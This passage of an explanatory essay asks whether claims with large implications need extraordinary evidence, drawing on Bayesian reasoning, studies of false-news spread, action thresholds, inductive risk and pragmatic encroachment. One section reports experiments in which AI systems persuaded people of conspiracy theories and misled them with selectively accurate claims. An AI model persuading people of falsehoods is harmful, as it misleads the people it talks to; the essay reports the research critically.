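| They repeat whatever excites them, true or false | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| They find the false claims more exciting | 10% | 50% | 0.2% |

Exciting and dull subjects give the same 9% as long as people check equally well, so a claim's popularity does not in itself count against it. If people repeat true and false claims at the same rate, hearing a claim leaves its probability at the prior of 1%. Hearing it lowers that probability only if people repeat false claims at a higher rate than true ones.

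The size heuristic depends on a comparison between large claims and small ones. If people checked small claims before repeating them but repeated large ones out of excitement, hearing a small claim with a prior of 1% could justify raising it to 9%, while hearing a large claim with the same prior would leave it at 1%. You would then be right to ask for more evidence for the large claim, but only because its size would be a clue to how it reached you.

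Letters about money fit this pattern. Suppose a town's residents receive 100 honest letters a year about money they are owed, 99 of them about small refunds and one about a large inheritance. Fraudsters send another 50 letters, all promising a fortune, because a large sum is as easy to invent as a small one. All the letters about small refunds are then honest, but only one of the 51 about a fortune is. A large sum is excellent evidence of fraud here, because fraudsters can choose the sum freely and honest writers can't. It would be poor evidence of fraud if you had learned of the inheritance by ringing the probate office yourself.

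A motive to lie makes a speaker's word weaker evidence, as it did for Laplace's witness who had bet on the number 79, but it does not make the claim itself improbable beforehand. Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* gives the example of someone who says they own a flat in New York and want to rent it to you. They might be running a scam, so you would want more proof, but only ordinary proof, such as the deeds. Similarly, if an AI company gains attention by warning about its own products, we should trust its unsupported word less, but we have no reason to lower our prior probability that the warning is true.

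### When false arguments sound convincing

People who want to spread a claim usually argue for it, and they keep the arguments that persuade. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes what this is like for the listener in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rearranges the history of the ancient Near East, and thought it was obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and each seemed obviously correct in turn.

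Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Several were nearly as gifted, and each seemed to have overwhelming evidence for a theory that ruled out the others. The competing theories explained Noah's flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or the waves from a meteor strike. At most one of four incompatible theories can be true, so if all four sound equally convincing and you know nothing else that separates them, you can't reasonably give any of them a probability above 25%. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

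He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness" and defends it with the odds rule. If false claims come with arguments as convincing as those for true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change your credence. In practice the ratio is rarely exactly 1. If advocates could convince you of 90% of true theories and 60% of false ones, the ratio would be 1.5, and an argument you couldn't answer should raise a credence of 1% to about 1.5%.

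leogao had a similar experience with a man campaigning for veganism in a public place. The man knew more about the subject, and said that he had had thousands of these conversations and had an answer to almost anything leogao might say. leogao thought this was probably true and that it didn't show he was right. leogao had once been on the other side, defending a position in which nobody could find a hole, and had later turned out to be wrong.

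Alexander limits his helplessness to fields that he knows little about and that attract notoriously deceptive arguments, and he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He adds that a person who refuses every weird-sounding belief will keep whatever beliefs their friends have, including astrology in some circles. Such a refusal protects established beliefs much as Hanson's change-blocking priors do, though Alexander's listener is only trying not to be fooled. Alexander is glad that a few people still take strange arguments seriously, because only they could discover that something basic is wrong.

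This reasoning gives no special support to the size heuristic. Someone who refuses to be moved by an argument keeps their prior for the claim, whatever its size. A false theory about Bronze Age pottery can sound as convincing as one about the Flood. Size matters only if false arguments for large claims are more convincing than those for small ones. They may be, since advocates have more reason to spend years improving an argument when much depends on it.

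### True but selectively reported evidence

An advocate can mislead you by choosing which true facts to mention, so checking the facts in an argument is not enough to protect you. Suppose a campaigner who wants a dam demolished has reports from 20 independent inspections. Each inspection has a 60% chance of finding something worrying if the dam is weak, and a 30% chance if it is sound. The campaigner shows you six worrying reports.

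If you thought these were the only six inspections, you would multiply the odds by 2 for each report and get a likelihood ratio of 64. But if you learned that she had 20 reports and would have shown you six worrying ones whenever she had that many, the ratio would be only about 1.7. She would almost certainly have at least six worrying reports if the dam were weak, but she would also have a 58% chance of having them if it were sound, because about six of the 20 inspections would turn up something by chance.

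The six reports are even more misleading if you then see the other 14 and none of them is worrying. A weak dam would hardly ever produce so many clean inspections, so all 20 reports together make it about 40 times more likely that the dam is sound. The campaigner has told you nothing false, but someone who took her six reports at face value would have become much more worried about the dam when they should have become less worried.

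*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a LessWrong post about errors in Bayesian reasoning, gives the general rule that you should update on the fact that you observed a piece of evidence, as well as on the evidence itself. If you hadn't seen a worrying report, you would often have seen no report rather than a reassuring one. So if a local newspaper reports every accident at the dam, a week without accident reports is slight evidence that the dam is in good order. It is much weaker evidence if the paper's owner also owns the dam.

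News is often selected because it is alarming. Newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings, so a reader could learn of a dozen real crashes and still have no idea how dangerous flying is. The reader would also need to know the number of flights, which news stories seldom include.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

A speaker's actions can support a claim when an honest person would take them more readily than a dishonest one. If an engineer says that a dam is about to fail and moves her family out of the valley, the move is better evidence than her words, because someone who was making it up would be less willing to move. A speaker can also bet on a prediction, publish the raw data for rivals to examine, or admit something that damages their own case.

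These signals show mainly that the speaker is sincere. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgement Day would come on 21 May. He was clearly sincere, but mistaken. Suppose that out of every 100 people who announce a disaster, 90 are scammers, nine are sincere but mistaken, and one is right. A signal given by every sincere person and no scammer would raise your credence that the speaker is right from 1% to 10%, and further proof of sincerity would not raise it any higher.

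People can also come to sincerely believe a claim because believing it benefits them. *Controlling for a thinker's big idea*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes experiments in which participants could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test. Participants tended to be overconfident, and their overconfidence made them more persuasive. Thinkers known for one big idea may therefore sound surer than they should, and the most confident of them may attract the most attention.

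Evidence that you can check without trusting the speaker avoids both problems. An astronomer who says that a comet is heading for Earth can publish its position, and anyone with a good enough telescope can look, so it wouldn't matter if she were known to lie. People without one can find out whether astronomers in rival countries have looked and what they saw. leogao's order, with proof of honesty first and detailed evidence later, makes sense when the evidence is hard to check, but if checking takes five minutes, the speaker may as well start with the evidence.

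### Why people who have studied an argument tend to accept it

The economist Philip Trammell has explained why it can be misleading to judge a claim by whether the people who have studied it most closely agree with it. People who find the first arguments for an unusual claim unconvincing usually stop there, so the next round of arguments mostly reaches people who were convinced by the first. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are believers, and this would happen even if the claim were false.

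Suppose an argument has ten steps, each listener has an 80% chance of accepting each step, and anyone who rejects a step leaves. Out of 1,000 listeners, about 134 reach the last step and 107 accept it, so 80% of the people who have heard the whole argument believe its conclusion. If all 1,000 had stayed to the end, only about 11% would have accepted every step.

The believers' position also feels safer than it is. The 893 people who left did so at ten different steps, and 80% of the people who considered each step saw nothing wrong with it. So a believer can truthfully tell each sceptic that most people find their objection unconvincing. But if the steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of being right, there is only about an 11% chance that all ten are right and the conclusion follows.

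Agreement among the listeners who stayed is therefore weak evidence for a claim. Their agreement doesn't show that the claim is false, because listeners would drop out of a sound ten-step argument in the same way. It would be better evidence if the listeners had been chosen at random and paid to hear the whole argument, or if the experts had entered the field before they had a view on the question. Few geologists who study volcanoes, for example, took up the subject because they already believed that a particular volcano would erupt.

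Some people use this filter deliberately. Email fraudsters often say that they are from Nigeria, even though nearly everybody has heard of the Nigerian scam. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the absurd story saves them work, because sceptical readers delete the email at once and the fraudsters spend their time only on people who may send money.

### What people pass on

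In 2018 Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published a study of stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. They traced about 126,000 cascades, or chains of retweets, on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, involving about three million people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people.

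If people are 1.7 times as likely to pass on a false story as a true one, a single repetition has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. That would lower a credence of 50% to 37%, and a credence of 1% to 0.6%. The correction should be larger for a story that has passed through many hands, because the small advantage compounds with each retelling. Even so, it is far smaller than the correction people make when they dismiss a claim outright because "things like that are always going round".

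The original study also reported that false stories spread through longer chains and more broadly. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021, comparing true and false cascades of the same size, and almost all of these differences disappeared. False stories tended to produce larger cascades, apparently because they were somewhat more infectious, but they seemed to travel in much the same way as true stories. The shape of a cascade would therefore be little help in spotting a falsehood.

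*A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found a similar difference in speed in Chilean Twitter posts about the country's mass protests and the COVID-19 pandemic. True content took six hours to reach a size that false content reached in two. The final cascades also differed in size, but the differences in depth and breadth were small enough to be due to chance. The study followed only replies, which made up about a fifth of the interactions.

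Fact-checkers usually choose stories that people are already arguing about. The true stories in these studies are therefore unusual, and most true news is left out of the comparison. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral partly addressed this by having students check a further set of stories that no fact-checking organisation had reviewed, and got similar results.

They also looked for the reason and, according to the summary in *An Information Diffusion Approach to Rumor Propagation and Identification on Twitter* (2020), found that false stories were often more novel. People replied to false stories with fear, disgust and surprise, and to true stories with anticipation, sadness, joy and trust. A story can be surprising and disgusting without having large consequences, such as a rumour that a restaurant serves rat meat, so the fear and surprise may support the size heuristic less than they appear to.

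Other researchers have run experiments to measure how much bad news attracts readers. From 2013 to 2015 the website Upworthy tested different headlines for its stories. It usually wrote four or five combinations of headline and picture for an article and showed them to visitors at random (*When curiosity gaps backfire*). Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed about 22,700 of these tests, with about 105,000 versions. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%.

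That is a small effect. Readers saw the headlines about 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times, or once every 65 views. One more negative word would add about one click per 2,800 views. Words expressing sadness also increased clicks, but words expressing fear slightly reduced them, so bad news and alarming news did not have the same effect in this setting. Since every headline in a test led to the same article, we can't tell from these experiments whether the articles behind negative headlines were less likely to be true.

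The effect on sharing may be larger. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, a 2024 study of about 95,000 articles from four British and American news sites, found that users were 1.9 times as likely to share links to negative articles. The study was observational, and the negative articles may have been about more important events. It also didn't measure accuracy. If people share bad news 1.9 times as often as good news, whether or not it is true, they will hear too much bad news, but each piece of it will be as likely to be true as before.

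### How well people resist false arguments

Alexander's defence of helplessness assumes that false arguments can be as convincing as true ones. Recent experiments with AI systems come close to testing this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the stance again.

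The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had done about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI systems moved opinions another 4.6 points. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

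The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54. When the experimenters limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the different kinds of persuader, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how much opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

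Participants were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". But most of the persuasion wore off. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

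That study did not tell its persuaders to argue for false conclusions, so its results on accuracy are only correlations. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) did assign the conclusion. It asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly gave each person an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a model without its usual safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. Chance could easily explain the difference in size between the two effects.

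True arguments were more likely to change people's minds by a large amount. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position, compared with 7% when it argued for one. So if a conversation in this experiment moved you that far, the AI was about 2.3 times as likely to be arguing against the theory as for it. A shift that large is evidence that the argument was true, but much weaker evidence than it seems when you feel thoroughly convinced.

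Costello and colleagues then told a standard model, with its safeguards in place, to use only accurate arguments. This instruction cut the amount it raised belief in the theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. The share of its checkable claims for the theories that were rated clearly false fell from 23% to about 6%. The model could still mislead people a little with mostly accurate claims, much as the campaigner did with her six reports.

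Persuading people of a claim also doesn't mean they will repeat it. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the AI's arguments against a conspiracy theory greatly improved what they wrote, while its arguments for one had little effect. If people behave like this outside experiments, fewer false beliefs will spread than one would expect from the changes in private belief. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, also almost never agreed to promote a conspiracy theory.

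### Does size predict falsehood?

The Twitter studies measured truth, novelty and emotion, the headline tests measured negative words, and the persuasion experiments measured how far people changed their minds. None of them rated claims by the size of their implications. A claim with large implications can be dull, such as a warning that a country's pension rules will bankrupt it in 30 years, or cheerful, like the first reports of cold fusion, and a negative story can be trivial.

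To test the size heuristic, researchers would need to rate the consequences of many claims without knowing which were true, and then measure how often people repeat true and false claims of each size. The heuristic holds only if false claims have a greater advantage over true ones among large claims than among small ones. This is quite possible, because someone inventing a story can make it as large as they like. But the advantage could also be smaller among large claims. More people have a reason to check a report that the water supply is poisoned than a report that a film star has moved house, so false reports of poisoned water may stop spreading sooner.

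How a claim reached you is a better guide to whether it is true than how large its implications are. A dam inspector files a report after every visit, whether the water at the base is muddy or clear, so she didn't report muddy water just because it was frightening. A video of muddy water may reach your phone because a million people found it frightening, and you can't tell how many videos of clear water nobody sent. If a neighbour forwards you the video, you can check it by asking the dam's owner for the inspector's last report.

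## How the stakes change the evidence needed to act

Suppose the inspector's report matches the video, and the people who live below the dam now put the chance that it will fail at 9%. The harm a flood would do matters a great deal to whether they should sleep at home tonight, though it played no part in that estimate.

### The action threshold

Suppose that a precaution costs C, and that it prevents a loss of L if the claim turns out to be true. People who take the precaution pay C either way. People who do nothing lose L with probability p, so their expected loss is p × L. The precaution is the better choice when p × L is greater than C, which means when

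p > C / L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. If evacuating the town costs 1 (C) and a flood would cause a loss of 100 (L), the threshold is 1%. For simplicity, this example assumes that 9% is the chance that the dam fails before engineers can make it safe, and that leaving town prevents the whole loss. The expected loss from staying is then 9, and leaving costs 1, so people should leave. Before the inspector found the muddy water, their credence that the dam would fail was 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss from staying was 0.01, so they were right to stay.

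If a mayor always ordered an evacuation when her credence in a flood was just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 evacuations would be unnecessary, but she would still have been right to order each one. False alarms do further harm, because people who have left home five times for nothing may refuse to go a sixth time. The mayor should include that harm in C.

The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence must be, by the odds rule, to raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to each action threshold.

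| Response | Cost of the response | Loss from a flood | Action threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 1 | 20 | 5% | 526 |
| Evacuate | 1 | 100 | 1% | 101 |
| Evacuate | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Demolish the dam | 50 | 100 | 50% | 9,999 |
| Demolish the dam | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 526 |

For a given response, a greater potential loss reduces the evidence needed to act, which is the opposite of what the size heuristic recommends. But people who make large claims often propose drastic responses too, and those require more evidence. Suppose a flood would do 100 units of damage. Someone who hears "the dam is failing, so we must demolish it" should ask for about a hundred times as much evidence as someone who hears "the dam is failing, so sleep at your sister's tonight".

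An irreversible response needs even more evidence. Suppose that demolition costs only 5 and a flood would cost 100, so the threshold is 5%. At a credence of 9%, demolishing the dam is better than doing nothing. But the town could also evacuate for one night at a cost of 1, send divers to find out for certain whether the dam is failing, and demolish it only if it is. That plan has an expected cost of 1 + (0.09 × 5), or 1.45, compared with 5 for demolishing the dam at once. Immediate demolition is the better plan only if the credence is above 80%, when the divers would probably just confirm that the dam is failing. The chance to wait and learn has therefore raised the threshold for demolition from 5% to 80%. It would not have this effect if waiting were itself dangerous.

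These calculations all require a credence, and some people would prefer a rule that doesn't. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which in its simplest form is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of leaving town is a loss of 1 and the worst outcome of staying is a loss of 100, so a town following the rule would evacuate every night, whether the water is muddy or clear. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objects that people who follow this rule behave as if nature were trying to hurt them. He grants that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but says we lack an account of when.

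### Inductive risk

Scientists often announce conclusions instead of probabilities, and the consequences of a mistake can then affect what they announce. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is unavoidable because part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should require much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

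Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project physicists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. In his examples of grave danger, the high standard applies to the claim that the drug or the bomb test is safe. People who use the size heuristic usually apply the high standard to the warning. Rudner's argument supports neither habit in general, because wrongly rejecting a claim of safety can be better or worse than wrongly accepting it. Patients may also die if a regulator wrongly rejects a safe drug.

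Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term that Carl Hempel introduced in 1965.

Jeffrey accepted Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion, that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a laboratory that tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The result might make people confident enough to vaccinate pet monkeys with the batch, but not children. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, its verdict will be wrong for either the doctor treating the children or the vet treating the monkeys. The strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because it is too strict for the vet. Jeffrey therefore thought the laboratory should give both of them the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

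Rudner had already tried to answer this proposal. He wrote that a scientist who says the probability is 98% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 98%, and so has made the same kind of value judgement one step later. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious against his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't look much like science as we know it. Textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probabilities.

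Rudner's answer is not convincing as it stands, because a gambler can be 98% confident that a horse will lose without first accepting any hypothesis about that figure. But a laboratory has to work out its figure, and Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found value judgements in that work.

Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats daily doses for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Researchers in such a study have to decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as an effect. If they require a larger difference, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. False alarms lead to unnecessary regulation, which costs industry money, while missed dangers harm the public. The researchers could reduce both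 errors by using more rats, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

Pathologists then had to decide which spots on the liver slides were cancers. Three groups examined the same slides from the female rats, and each counted a different number of tumours. The first group examined them in 1978, the second in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the third in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The seven pathologists in the third group settled disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin limits after their count.

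Hiding the doses from the pathologists couldn't keep the consequences from influencing their judgement, as it normally would, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other damage that any pathologist would recognise. Most of the borderline spots were in those rats, so the pathologists knew that calling a borderline spot harmless rather than cancerous would make dioxins look safer. Douglas argues that they had to consider which mistake would be worse, because nobody who later read their totals could do it for them.

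She doesn't think the consequences are evidence. How much harm dioxins would do to the public has no bearing on whether a particular spot is cancerous, and she has no sympathy for pathologists who see what they want to see. Her argument applies only where the evidence doesn't settle the question and someone still has to record an answer.

The pathologists could have avoided some of the problem by counting borderline spots separately, so that regulators could see how much depended on them. But a long study involves too many small decisions to report them all. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results. For example, if a scale offers only "unlikely", "possible" and "likely", an adviser whose credence lies near a boundary has to choose a side, and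 may reasonably ask which error would do more harm.

This makes it hard to infer an expert's credence from their verdict. If a panel does not accept a claim, its members may think the claim improbable, or they may think it quite probable but fear the results of endorsing it wrongly. The same caution can also be counted twice. If a pathologist calls every borderline spot a cancer to be safe, and a regulator then adds a safety margin, the public gets two margins whose combined size nobody knows.

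### Do the stakes affect what we know?

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and argue that the stakes affect what a person knows. They call this view pragmatic encroachment and usually defend it with a pair of stories about a bank. Keith DeRose published the original pair in 1992. In Jason Stanley's 2005 version, a woman called Hannah is driving home on a Friday with a pay cheque. The queue at the bank is long, and she found it open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she thinks of coming back tomorrow.

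In the first story, it hardly matters when Hannah deposits the money. She says she knows the bank will be open, and most readers find that reasonable. In the second story, she has a large bill to pay and will be in serious trouble if the money isn't in her account by Monday. Her wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours, and Hannah admits she doesn't know the bank will be open. This also sounds right, although her evidence is the same in both stories.

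The action threshold explains why she should act differently. Suppose her credence that the bank will be closed is 5%, and that queueing costs 1. If missing the deposit would cost 2, the threshold for queueing is 50% and she should drive home. If missing it would cost 100, the threshold is 1% and she should join the queue. None of this requires her knowledge to change. The argument that it does change comes from Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, and applied to Hannah it goes like this:

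1. When little is at stake, Hannah knows that the bank will be open tomorrow.
2. In both stories, she knows that if the bank will be open, driving home will turn out better than queueing.
3. So if she knows that it will be open, she knows that driving home will turn out better.
4. Anyone who knows which of their options will turn out best should choose it.
5. When a lot is at stake, Hannah should not drive home.
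6. So when a lot is at stake, she does not know that the bank will be open.

Premise 4 states the principle that if you know something, it is rational to act as if it is true. Someone could escape the argument by rejecting premise 1 and saying that knowledge requires certainty, but then we would know very little.

The conclusion has strange consequences, as Fantl and McGrath admit. A person who has checked the bank's hours twice may not know that it will be open, while a stranger who has checked once and has nothing to lose does know. Hannah would also have to say that she would know the bank's hours if her bill were smaller.

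Defenders of the traditional view, purism, hold that knowledge depends only on things that bear on the truth, such as evidence and reliability. They explain Hannah's second answer in other ways. Jennifer Nagel suggests that worry stops Hannah from having a settled belief. Jessica Brown suggests that if Hannah said "I know", it would be true but would mislead her wife about whether to queue. DeRose himself thinks that the word "know" sets a more demanding standard in a conversation where more is at stake. McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines a reply that accepts a link between knowledge and reasons for action but denies that the stakes change what anyone knows. On one version, Hannah still knows that the bank will be open, but something about her situation defeats the reason that this knowledge would normally give her to drive home.

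Psychological experiments have not settled the matter. In the earliest, from around 2010, people read one of the stories and said whether the character knew, and the stakes generally made no significant difference. Later experimenters asked how much checking the character had to do to count as knowing, and people asked for more when the stakes were higher. Critics replied that participants might have been saying how much the character should check before acting.

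In the first of three experiments in *Are Folks Purists or Pragmatic Encroachers?*, Wu (2023) had 272 Chinese participants each read a story about a bank, an airport or spelling, with high or low stakes. They judged whether the character knew the fact in question and, separately, whether the character needed more information before acting. The stakes affected their judgements about action much more than their judgements about knowledge, and Wu concludes that ordinary people lean towards purism, the view that whether someone knows something doesn't depend on the stakes. Only 39 to 50 people read each version of each story, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Even a perfect survey would only show how people use the word "know", and philosophers on both sides can say that this use is sometimes mistaken.

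We don't need to resolve this dispute to decide whether large claims are less probable. Fantl and McGrath think that the stakes change what Hannah knows, but not how probable it is that the bank will be open. Stanley goes further and thinks that her evidence and probabilities change too. In response, Fantl and McGrath imagine someone who offers you a high-stakes bet that a die will land on six. The offer doesn't make a six less likely or the other five numbers more likely.

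If pragmatic encroachment is true, it will often help the person giving the warning. When a city lies below the dam, people need better evidence before they can say they know the dam will hold, but a neighbour can suggest a cheap precaution without knowing that the dam will fail.

Baumann (2024) points out in *What's A(t) Stake?* that philosophers have rarely analysed the word "stakes", and distinguishes the stakes of events, of knowledge and of actions. Only the consequences of what we might do can determine how much evidence we need before acting. An exploding star in another galaxy may destroy whole planets, but no decision on Earth depends on it.

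### Acting on long chains of inference

Someone who accepts the action threshold can still worry about large claims, because both the probability and the loss may come from an untested argument. XiXiDu's *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* raises this concern. The LessWrong post was prompted by an exchange between Holden Karnofsky and Louie Helm, who was raising money for the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI. In the discussion of a fundraising appeal by Louie (2011), one participant explained that asking for extraordinary evidence is different from disregarding a claim altogether. XiXiDu wanted to ask for extraordinary evidence. The post recommends using our best methods of reasoning but refusing to follow them all the way to extraordinary actions.

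XiXiDu argues that the more harm an action would do if the reasoning behind it were wrong, the more we should insist on direct evidence, and that we should give more weight to the consequences of being wrong than to those of being right. The reason is that our reasoning may be unreliable, not that the conclusions are weird. Methods such as Bayes' rule and expected value work well on everyday problems, but puzzles like Pascal's mugging suggest that they may fail in extreme cases. A chain of plausible inferences may also take us many steps beyond the last one that anybody checked against the world.

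The ten-step argument discussed earlier had only about an 11% chance of being sound, although each step was 80% likely to be right. That would be more than enough to justify a night's evacuation with a threshold of 1%, but too little to justify a demolition with a threshold of 50%.

The action threshold already includes the harm that XiXiDu worries about. Suppose an action does B worth of good if the claim is true and H worth of harm if it is false. Acting is better when

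p > H / (H + B).

If B is 100 and H is 1, the threshold is about 1%. If H is also 100, it is 50%. The earlier rule is the special case in which H is C and B is L − C. We should demand more of an argument for a harmful action, but we don't need an extra rule for this because the threshold already accounts for the harm. Giving the harm more weight because it is large would count it twice.

XiXiDu's advice makes more sense when the estimates of harm and benefit come from different sources. The harm from demolishing a dam is easy to estimate, because the town can find out what the dam cost to build. The estimated benefit of an unprecedented action may rest on the same untested reasoning as the probability, so it is much rougher and probably too high, and we should lower it towards what similar actions have achieved. XiXiDu supported research into the dangers of AI but objected to drastic action.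 Both judgements may be right without a special discount for extraordinary claims, because research costs little and can be stopped.

The main reply in the discussion was to ask "compared to what?" If a formal method solves a certain kind of problem more reliably than your intuition, its mistakes are a good reason to look for a better method but a poor reason to go back to your intuition in the meantime. XiXiDu answered that we should test the method and be cautious about any large action it recommends. The questioner replied that if you still disagree with the method's recommendation after testing it, you have to choose between the two, and either choice could be wrong.

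XiXiDu admitted having no general answer, but would trust intuition over a theory that told people to walk into death camps. That is sensible, and the questioner's view allows for it, because someone can be more confident that death camps are terrible than that a piece of game theory is correct. An engineer can likewise reject a design for a perpetual motion machine before finding its flaw. But in these cases a lot of experience supports the intuition. When people have no experience of a problem, they have no particular reason to trust their intuition about it either.

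The rule also has a gap, because doing nothing can have very large consequences too. Suppose a mayor refuses to evacuate because the engineer's case involves seepage, erosion inside the dam and several other steps that nobody has observed directly. If the mayor is wrong, hundreds of people may drown. Avoiding large mistakes therefore does not always mean waiting. Another reader asked whether a shout of "look out for that deer in the road!" would count as an extraordinary claim, since swerving is dangerous, but a driver who waits for better evidence will hit the deer.

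### When a large claim deserves more investigation

XiXiDu and the critics agreed that testing is worthwhile, and a claim's large implications can be a good reason to spend more on testing it. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that something will go wrong, and a precaution would cost 20. A perfect test would tell you whether you need the precaution.

If the loss would be 1,000, the action threshold is 2%. Your credence is only 1%, so without the test you would do nothing and have an expected loss of 10. With the test, you would pay for the precaution only in the 1% of cases where you need it, at an expected cost of 0.2. The test therefore saves 9.8, so it is worth paying up to that much for it. If the loss would be only 100, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1 and the test is worth 0.8.

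| Loss | Action threshold | Best choice without a test | Expected cost of that choice | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never worth acting | Do nothing | 0.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | Do nothing | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2% | Do nothing | 10 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Take the precaution | 20 | 19.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | Take the precaution | 20 | 19.8 |

A test becomes more valuable as the potential loss grows, until the loss is so large that you would take the precaution without testing. Beyond that point, a test can only spare you an unnecessary precaution. The most valuable tests are those that could change your mind about a burdensome response.

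Because real tests make mistakes, the size of the loss matters even more. Suppose a test detects 90% of real problems but gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing is wrong. An alarm then raises your credence from 1% to about 15%. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold for acting is 2%, so 15% is well above it, and the test is worth about 7.8. If the loss is 100, the threshold is 20%, so you would do nothing even after an alarm, and the test is worth nothing because no result would change what you do.

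Jeffrey found a similar argument in Plato's *Meno*. Meno doubts that anyone can gain knowledge by inquiry, and Socrates replies that people will be better and braver if they try. Jeffrey interprets this reply as a claim about expected value. If gaining knowledge is 1,000 times as good as a wasted effort is bad, inquiring is rational even if the chance of success is only 1 in 1,000.

But there are far more alarming claims than anyone could investigate, which was leogao's reason for rejecting many of them unexamined. Suppose you hear 10,000 warnings, only one of which is true. Ignoring the true one would lose you 1,000, the precaution against each threat costs 20, and fully investigating a warning costs 1. Investigating them all would cost 10,000 and save you only 980, the 1,000 loss you avoid minus the 20 for the precaution, so you would do much better to ignore them all.

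You would do better still to start with a quick look at each warning. Suppose a quick look costs 0.01, never rejects a true warning and rejects 99% of the false ones. After spending 100 on quick looks, you would have about 101 warnings left, including the true one. Investigating those would cost another 101, so you would spend about 201 in total to save 980.

A quick look of this kind might mean finding out whether the person giving the warning has seen anything directly, or whether anyone without an interest in it has checked. Sorting the warnings by the size of the claimed loss would be a mistake, because anyone inventing a warning can easily name a large figure. The claimed loss should determine how much to investigate only after you have some independent reason to believe the figure.

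People can also share the cost of gathering evidence. A thousand families threatened by a flood don't each need to hire a diver, because one honest inspection is enough for all of them. The same applies to Douglas's rat studies. A study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate, but among ten million people that rise would mean 100,000 extra cases. A larger study could therefore be worth many times what it costs, even though no single person would pay for it.

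An investigation is worthwhile only if it can produce an answer in time to act on it. Sending divers to inspect a dam doesn't help if they need a month and the dam may burst this week. Nobody can test the magic powers that Pascal's mugger claims to have, so investigating his claim is pointless, however many lives he says are at stake.

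## What probability AI catastrophe should start from

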